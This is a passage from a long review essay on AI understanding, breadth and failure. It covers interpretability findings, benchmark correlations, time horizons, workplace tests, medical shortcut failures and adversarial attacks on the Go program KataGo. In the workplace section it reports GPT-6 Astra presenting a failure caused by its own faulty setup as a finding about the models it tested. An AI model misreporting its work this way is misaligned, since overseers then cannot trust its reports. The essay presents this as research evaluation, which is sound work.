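4. Later layers subtract 12 from 14, which leaves 2, or February.

The model sends all these problems through the same decimal calculator, which looks more like a general procedure than a separate collection of calendar patterns. The researchers had expected it to add months on a circle with 12 positions. The model does have such a circle, and using it would have made step 4 unnecessary.

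### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. At the level of concepts, a model connects different appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does by responding to both the bridge's name in Greek and a photograph of it. At the level of facts, a model connects concepts in a way that matches the world, such as Michael Jordan with basketball. It can also track facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with the state of its board. At the level of principles, a model replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the small network's method for adding on a clock.

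Concepts are the easiest level to demonstrate, but finding them is weak evidence that a model understands a subject. A model could have features for fever, infection and aspirin without representing how they affect one another. Replacing Texas with California gave better evidence, because the model used the relation between a state and its capital to reach a new answer. Clear examples of principles in large models are rarer, and the shared calculator in Llama is among the best.

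A model that reaches any of these levels still uses simpler methods as well. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general procedures, which often work in parallel. They cite a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues removed parts of a model that mattered only for particular inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

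The mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Researchers found one that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from two premises, but others respond to whether the statements sound plausible. The model was therefore more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than this equally valid one: apples are vegetations, vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions.

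In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing when it has machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the subject, the case activates that machinery correctly, and the machinery controls the output. This machinery may include heuristics. The rough estimate of 92, for example, would be useless alone, but it contributes to an exact method. Finding a heuristic in a model therefore does not by itself show that the model lacks understanding.

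They also argue that failure is weak evidence that understanding is absent. In one study, models failed to match up parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Success can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive. It did well, but it relied partly on the names of actors who appeared more often in positive or negative reviews. Changing a name often reversed its judgment.

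If a model can understand something and still get it wrong, a defender of this account can attribute any failure to reliable mechanisms that were inactive or overridden by others. The parentheses study avoids this problem because researchers found the reliable mechanisms and made them work. Nobody has done this for GPT-4o, which explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but didn't follow it, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that its behaviour can't show whether it had the right mechanisms. Whether the model had them also makes little difference to a user who needs the poem to rhyme.

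### Fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers a more pessimistic hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, but were produced in different ways. Some evolved through an open-ended process in which people chose the images they found interesting, and others came from ordinary training. In the evolved networks, separate parts tended to control meaningful aspects of the image. In the ordinary ones, the information was "fractured", with one regularity spread over unconnected parts, and "entangled", with unrelated aspects mixed together. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same fault, and that it may harm their ability to generalise, create and keep learning.

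A network that draws one picture has little need to organise its knowledge for other uses, so the comparison is only suggestive about language models. The evidence from language models is mixed. Separate machinery for adding and for explaining addition fits the hypothesis, but the shared machinery for calculation in Llama and the features that Claude uses in several languages count against a strong version of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may be more unified in this respect.

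Having several mechanisms for one task can be useful, since one can take over when another fails. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could perform a task by themselves, and penalised the reuse of connections from earlier searches. Across twenty searches, they found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable. A traced mechanism may therefore be only one of several ways a model can get an answer. Even if removing a mechanism doesn't change the answer, the model may still use it at times.

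### How much the methods explain

Researchers selected the traced examples from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their stand-in for the model also copied some of the ways the model routes information between words without explaining them. The model may use good internal models, shortcuts or something nobody has thought of in the remaining cases, so neither critics nor defenders can assume that what is unexplained supports them.

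Some apparent features may come from the method itself. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can pick up statistical artefacts, and cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues reporting that the method can find interpretable features even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. An interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned something. The evidence has to come mainly from the interventions, because it is hard to see how an artefact could make a model answer "Sacramento".

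The models studied are also older than the systems people use. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. None of these studies examined the systems that proved new theorems in 2026. Queloz and Beckmann argue that if small models can form general mechanisms, larger ones should be able to as well, and they cite research suggesting that larger models, if anything, generalise better. They concede that a model that can form such mechanisms may not rely on them. They also note that leading companies increasingly publish interpretability evidence with new models.

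In 2026, Venhoff and colleagues found that the written reasoning of models trained to reason consists largely of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The patterns of activity for these moves already existed in the model before its reasoning training. A simple program that chose the next move and nudged the original model towards it closed most of the gap between the original model and the reasoning model. In this case, the extra training seems to have taught the model mainly when to use abilities it already had. This complicates the argument that training by reward teaches models entirely new methods, but it doesn't show that such training never does.

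### Internal structure and feeling

The interventions refute the claim that large language models never understand anything in the internal-structure sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, and changing that step changed the answer as predicted. But a finding about one question can't establish that a model understands geography, let alone most of what it writes about. To support a broader claim, researchers would have to show that the same connections guide its answers across many varied questions, including ones where a shortcut would give a different answer. The shared addition mechanism in Llama comes closest to this standard, but arithmetic is much easier to describe completely than medicine or law.

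These methods identify what an internal state responds to and what effects it has, so they can't settle whether a model consciously experiences understanding. If two systems had the same internal states, with the same causes and effects, every probe and intervention would give the same result for both, even if only one was conscious. A feature for pain might show that a model represents pain and uses that representation when it writes about injuries, but it wouldn't show that the model feels pain. Someone who thinks the right internal organisation is sufficient for consciousness could treat these findings as relevant, but would need an independent argument for that theory.

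Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as a bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features, and Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly described how it had added two numbers.

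## Measurements of how narrow current systems are

For most of AI's history, nobody needed to measure how narrow the systems were, because each program did one job. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, took a board position and returned a move. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* says that "it was nonsense to ask it to do anything else". A program that checks mammograms for breast cancer is narrow in the same way, because it scores each image for one disease and cannot report any other.

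A program could also be limited to part of the task it was named for. In *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Richard Granger writes that researchers in the late 1990s believed they were succeeding at handwriting recognition, with published hit rates such as 91.4%. Then websites began showing visitors distorted letters, called CAPTCHAs, to keep automated programs out. People read them easily, but the handwriting programs did very badly. By Granger's account, about 14 years passed before anyone published a method that could reliably read many of the popular CAPTCHAs.

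Soon after the language model GPT-3 appeared, Granger concluded that AI's successes were in "circumscribed tasks" such as games and product recommendations. That was a fair summary of the field, but language models were already becoming an exception. According to Epoch AI, models that had only learned to predict ordinary web text were overtaking specialised programs on one language task after another. A user could also give such a model a new task just by describing it. Since people can put almost any intellectual task into words, the model's inputs and outputs don't confine it to one job. It may still do most jobs badly, so its breadth now has to be measured.

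### Whether scores rise and fall together

One way to measure narrowness is to check whether models that do well on one kind of test also do well on unrelated kinds. If each skill were separate, a model's score in mathematics would be little help in predicting its score in history.

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the method to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on diverse mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed a single underlying ability, g, to explain this. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

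In the simplest version of the method, researchers put all scores on a common scale and treat each one as

score on test i = λᵢ × g + remainder

The loading λᵢ measures how strongly test i depends on g. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, and g accounts for λᵢ² of the variation in each. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the correlation would be 0.72, and g would account for 64% of the variation on one test and 81% on the other. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations, then average the squared loadings to get the share of variation that g explains overall.

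*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) measured how strongly language models' scores on different tests correlate. The final version, from 2024, uses 591 models from a public repository and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

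The exact percentage is less certain than the general pattern. Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a general factor above four separate abilities, but that statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the 65.6% comes from a different one they chose after exploring the data. Their three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost the same test, and none of the 12 tests involved spatial reasoning. Similar tests make a general factor look stronger. But the correlations between tests across models also exceed the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of purely verbal tests in people. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only "achievement", meaning what a model picked up in training.

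### The capability index

The research group Epoch AI has more recent data. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Few models have taken all 41, so the index has to compare some models indirectly. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took a harder one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the calculation, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability C should get roughly this share of a benchmark with difficulty D:

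score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. (In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group moved to a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.)

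The evidence for a general ability is that the formula fits well. The existence of the index is not evidence, because the formula assumes that one number per model is enough. Epoch AI also analysed the scores without that assumption. The weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation accounted for about half of it, and the weights were all positive and fairly even. However, many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

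A simpler check is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. Epoch AI found a median correlation between rankings of 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. But much of this correlation could come from the models' ages, because the comparison runs from GPT-2 to the models of 2025. In the same way, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size in a group of toddlers and adults, because both increase with age. Epoch AI acknowledges that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

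The number of factors also depends on which models researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found three factors, Ilić and Gignac found one, and Epoch AI found two. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the population of models.

All these analyses are also limited because they detect only differences between models. If every model failed completely at some task, that task would add no variation, and the general factor would look just as strong. A strong general factor therefore shows that models' skills tend to improve together, but not that those skills cover everything a person can do.

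### One ability or many investments

Scores on different benchmarks could rise together even if the critics are right that AI systems are narrow. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the alternative, "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but rich companies pay to develop all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

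Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest pattern in its data. Models that fit this pattern are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because the five models that fit it best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 fitted it least. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, but later models still differ in this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of the index, but 164 on a software version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

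In either world, one model can provide both a translation and tax advice. The difference would show on tasks that no developer had prepared for, where a model from the contingent world should do badly. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that models haven't trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor, but outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are perhaps the closest to such a test, and the two models that top the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also scored best on them under the standard harness. This supports the deep world only mildly, because their developers may have trained them on similar games.

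Both explanations are probably partly true. Early language models acquired many skills that nobody had trained separately. But companies now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if one kind of training improved everything.

### A profile of ten abilities

Comparing models with one another can't reveal what they all lack, so *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares them with people. It defines general AI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities. These come from a leading theory of human intelligence, the same one Ilić and Gignac used to classify their tests. The ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, vision and speed.

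GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A new employee remembers next month what colleagues explained today, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model therefore starts each conversation without what it learned in the last one, unless software saves notes and feeds them back in.

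A total score can hide how much a gap in one ability matters. A model with 10 points for every ability except memory, and 0 for memory, would score 90, but an employer might still find it useless for a job that takes a year to learn. The choice of abilities is also debatable, because tests that measure an ability well in people may not measure the same thing in a machine.

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and the profile has improved in places, though memory seems to have improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, so that they could learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI saw little evidence that they did. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later, made good use of its own notes in ARC-AGI-3, but carrying a rule from one level of a game to the next is much easier than accumulating experience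 over months.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that applies to any task with a clear result. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. Models succeed less often as the human time increases. The time at which a model succeeds half the time is its "time horizon", h. For a task that takes people a time t, the chance of success is roughly

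P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k sets how quickly success falls off. Suppose h is 60 minutes and k is 0.86. The model would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The horizon says nothing about how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour in early 2025. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

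The time horizon varies widely between fields. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated it for other benchmarks, using rougher figures for how long the tasks take humans. Horizons in software, competition mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter, a couple of minutes at most for many models, but they were growing at a similar rate.

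METR also estimated that Tesla's driving software was improving at a rate of about one doubling every 20 months. This is a separate system that only drives, so its slower progress is not evidence about how uneven any language model is.

Computer use has since improved a lot, judging by a test that combines clicking with long stretches of unaided play. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to finish the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models had probably read a lot about the game, which is nearly ten years old. But GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of attempts at the hardest difficulty of a sequel released in 2026, where top players win about 95%, so its skill doesn't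 come only from reading about the original.

### Paid projects and office work

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, but most jobs also include tasks that aren't. The Remote Labor Index therefore uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. Human judges count a result as a success only if it is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of that gain came from better software around the models.

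In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas, including graphic design, short research articles and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much context as a new employee, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt without help. The score was the share of the requirements for a human employee that the model's work met. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

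They stress that 65% counts as failing the task, because a manager would have sent the work back. Their examples suggest that the missing 35% contained the harder part of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own setup. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a clean one.

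Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on the capability index, so the index doesn't measure something that matters in this work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so letting them check their own work is risky.

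The result "none on any task" makes models look less capable than they are, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models can do. Hong and colleagues had dropped making basic charts from the October test, since Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try and Epoch AI had partly automated the job. If easy tasks keep being removed, the test will continue to show failure until almost no tasks are left. The results also come from a dozen or so tasks at one organisation, and another employer's standards might be easier or harder to meet.

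Low scores on a deliberately hard test need the same care. The consultancy SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12%. A program that could do only one thing would not be competitive across these fields. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering, a weakness Lee had also found in its predecessor.

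### Judging research and moving a body

The weakest results come from a test of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and *TASTE* estimates that humans would reach 77%. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score five points either way, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

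The sample is too small to conclude that the newer models judge proposals worse than the older ones. But the test shows no sign of improvement over months in which AI settled several famous problems in mathematics. This may be partly because research proposals have no equivalent of a proof checker, and experts often disagree about which proposal is better.

Controlling a robot is very different from writing text. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That success rate would be far too low for a household robot, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle. But the 61 successes matter more than the 39 failures as evidence about narrowness, because a narrow system such as AlphaGo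 could not have attempted the tasks at all.

### Narrow and uneven

An AI system that can't do a task may be narrow, or it may only be uneven, meaning that it does many kinds of task but does some far better than others. The leading language models of late 2026 are uneven. A single model can master unfamiliar games, win more than a third of its attempts at a hard new video game, and do two thirds of what an employer requires, but pick the better research proposal no more often than chance.

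People's abilities are uneven too, but in ways that other people know how to predict. Someone who can design an experiment will normally notice when a fifth of the runs fail because of the setup. A language model that can design the same experiment may not notice, so impressive results in one field don't guarantee competence in another. But a model's narrowness doesn't prove that it will fail in a particular field. That has to be tested, and the result may change within months.

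Many other systems are still narrow. Chess engines, spam filters, card-fraud detectors, face-matching software, film recommenders, protein-structure predictors and most programs that read medical scans each do one kind of task, and very large numbers of people depend on them. Some specialised language models are also still used alongside general ones. Epoch AI mentions Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. Narrow programs are often cheaper and faster than general models, and they can be better at their own task. General models can also use them as tools. A chatbot that plays chess badly, for example, could play it superbly by passing the position to a chess engine.

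## Failures of narrow systems in use

A narrow program can do very well in tests and still fail once people rely on it. Researchers have traced how this happened, or nearly happened, in three kinds of medical program and in Go programs stronger than any human.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). One of the data sets covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, and recorded 46 facts about each, such as age, heart rate and history of asthma.

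Researchers usually score such models by their AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted risk factors.

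Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of the others. But without hospital treatment, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive.

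An ordinary accuracy test can't catch this error. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so learning the rule improved a model's score. None of the 46 facts recorded the treatment, and the program had no other knowledge of medicine. People found the error only because they could read the rule and knew enough to doubt it.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for real patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

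This caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the same data to train a newer readable model, one that shows how each fact about a patient raises or lowers the risk. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. It had learned to treat asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, probably all for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and says that nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. Removing asthma from the networks would probably have left several similar errors.

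### Markings on X-rays

A model that reads images can pick up a misleading pattern from something as small as a printed mark. Suppose hospital A uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and the scanner prints a mark on each image. The mark then agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of hospital A's images. At hospital B, which uses its scanners differently, it agrees in only 50%. One model relies on the mark and another on the real sign of disease, which is harder to see:

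| Share of correct answers | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the mark | 95% | 50% |
| Model that relies on the real sign | 85% | 85% |

Developers who test both models at hospital A will pick the first, which is no better than a coin toss at hospital B. Adding a few images from hospital B to the test doesn't change their choice, because the first model still scores higher as long as more than 78% of the test images come from hospital A (0.78 × 95 + 0.22 × 50 is about 85).

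In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this effect in real images. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on new images from both institutions and from a third source in Indiana. About 34% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's. A program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital would therefore have scored an AUC of 0.861.

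The networks could easily have used this trick, because a network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most regions of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

To test whether the networks did use it, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals:

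| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on new images from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the differences between the hospitals grew, the networks did better on the familiar hospitals and apparently worse in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance. The first row also suggests balancing the training data so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

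Researchers could not balance the training data for many of the programs they built early in the pandemic to detect COVID-19, because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on two different collections. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from their own collection, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other.

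The researchers then changed the images to find out which features the networks were using. X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the image sources. When the researchers replaced the marker on one healthy patient's X-ray with one from a COVID-19 patient's, the network's estimated probability that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

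DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a test at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut. Their networks also used the position of the patient's shoulders, a clue that worked in both collections. A better score at an outside hospital can therefore come from a shortcut that also works there.

Developers can also train a network to ignore a shortcut, but only once someone has identified it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a network trained to ignore the direction from which an X-ray was taken did better at outside hospitals than a standard network.

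### An alarm for sepsis

The X-ray networks were research models, but hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often find hard to recognise early. More than half of US hospitals use medical-record software from Epic Systems, which released the model in 2018 to score patients' risk several times an hour. Epic had based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

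Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that it also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

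Epic disputed the study. Its results differed from the study's partly because it defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, but an alarm is of little use by then. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

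A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much this matters. It covered 77,000 patients and calculated the AUC three times:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| From before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| From before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

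Before doctors ordered the test, the model did little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that its predictions relied on orders and treatments that reflected the doctors' suspicions. The pneumonia models had made a related mistake, since they too learned from records that reflect both what doctors did and how ill the patients were.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied greatly between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

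In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different learning method and can be tuned to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and it performed better than the first version at every site. For scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The new version therefore seems to have largely overcome the first one's main fault. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

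The second version still raises many false alarms, but this is weak evidence that it has learned the wrong thing, because any imperfect alarm for a rare condition has this problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at three hospitals near Boston, where about 33 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of those, or about 20, and 12.4% of the other 967, or about 120. Only about one in seven flagged stays therefore involved sepsis, even though the model correctly did not flag about seven in eight of the stays without it.

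Tuttle and colleagues also show that the model's measured performance depends on what counts as a prediction. They got an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The second method produced 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance, partly because it leaves out false alarms for sepsis patients long before they became ill. Their hospitals had not tuned the model. Wong and colleagues got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 from individual predictions with tuned versions, using a 12-hour window, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

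### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is much stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its training took less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

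The first attacker found a trick that made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker. The new attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to save the ring in time and lost all of it.

The new attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

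Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three repairs:

1. KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.
2. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as that KataGo, beat it 81% of the time when it examined 512 positions per move, though less often when it examined more.
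3. They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Ring attacks beat it too, so the original design was not the cause.

The researchers suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself rarely encounters strange plans. The taxi network trained only on shortest routes had a similar weakness, since its data contained few detours.

The successful new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. People find the old and new rings about equally easy to defend against. The retrained programs therefore seem to have learned to recognise particular rings, rather than learning that a surrounded ring is in danger. In the performance sense, KataGo did not understand something a beginner can learn in minutes, even though it played the rest of the game better than anyone alive.

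The contest was unfair in that the attacker could practise as long as it needed against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A human champion would probably notice the plan after losing to it once or twice. Ordinary players also have little reason to try the plan, so KataGo could win nearly all its normal games despite the fault. How often such a fault causes a loss depends mostly on whether someone is looking for it.

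### The limits of case reports

Case reports like these can show that a failure happens and explain how. The explanations are convincing because researchers tested several of them, for example by swapping a marker or changing the pneumonia rates. But the reports can't show how common such failures are, because people seldom write about programs that work as expected.

Failures can also go unreported. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and a hospital that never tests its tool will not find a fault like the one at Michigan. The published cases could therefore make failures look more or less common than they are. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would have to choose programs before knowing how well they work, then test them all in the same way.

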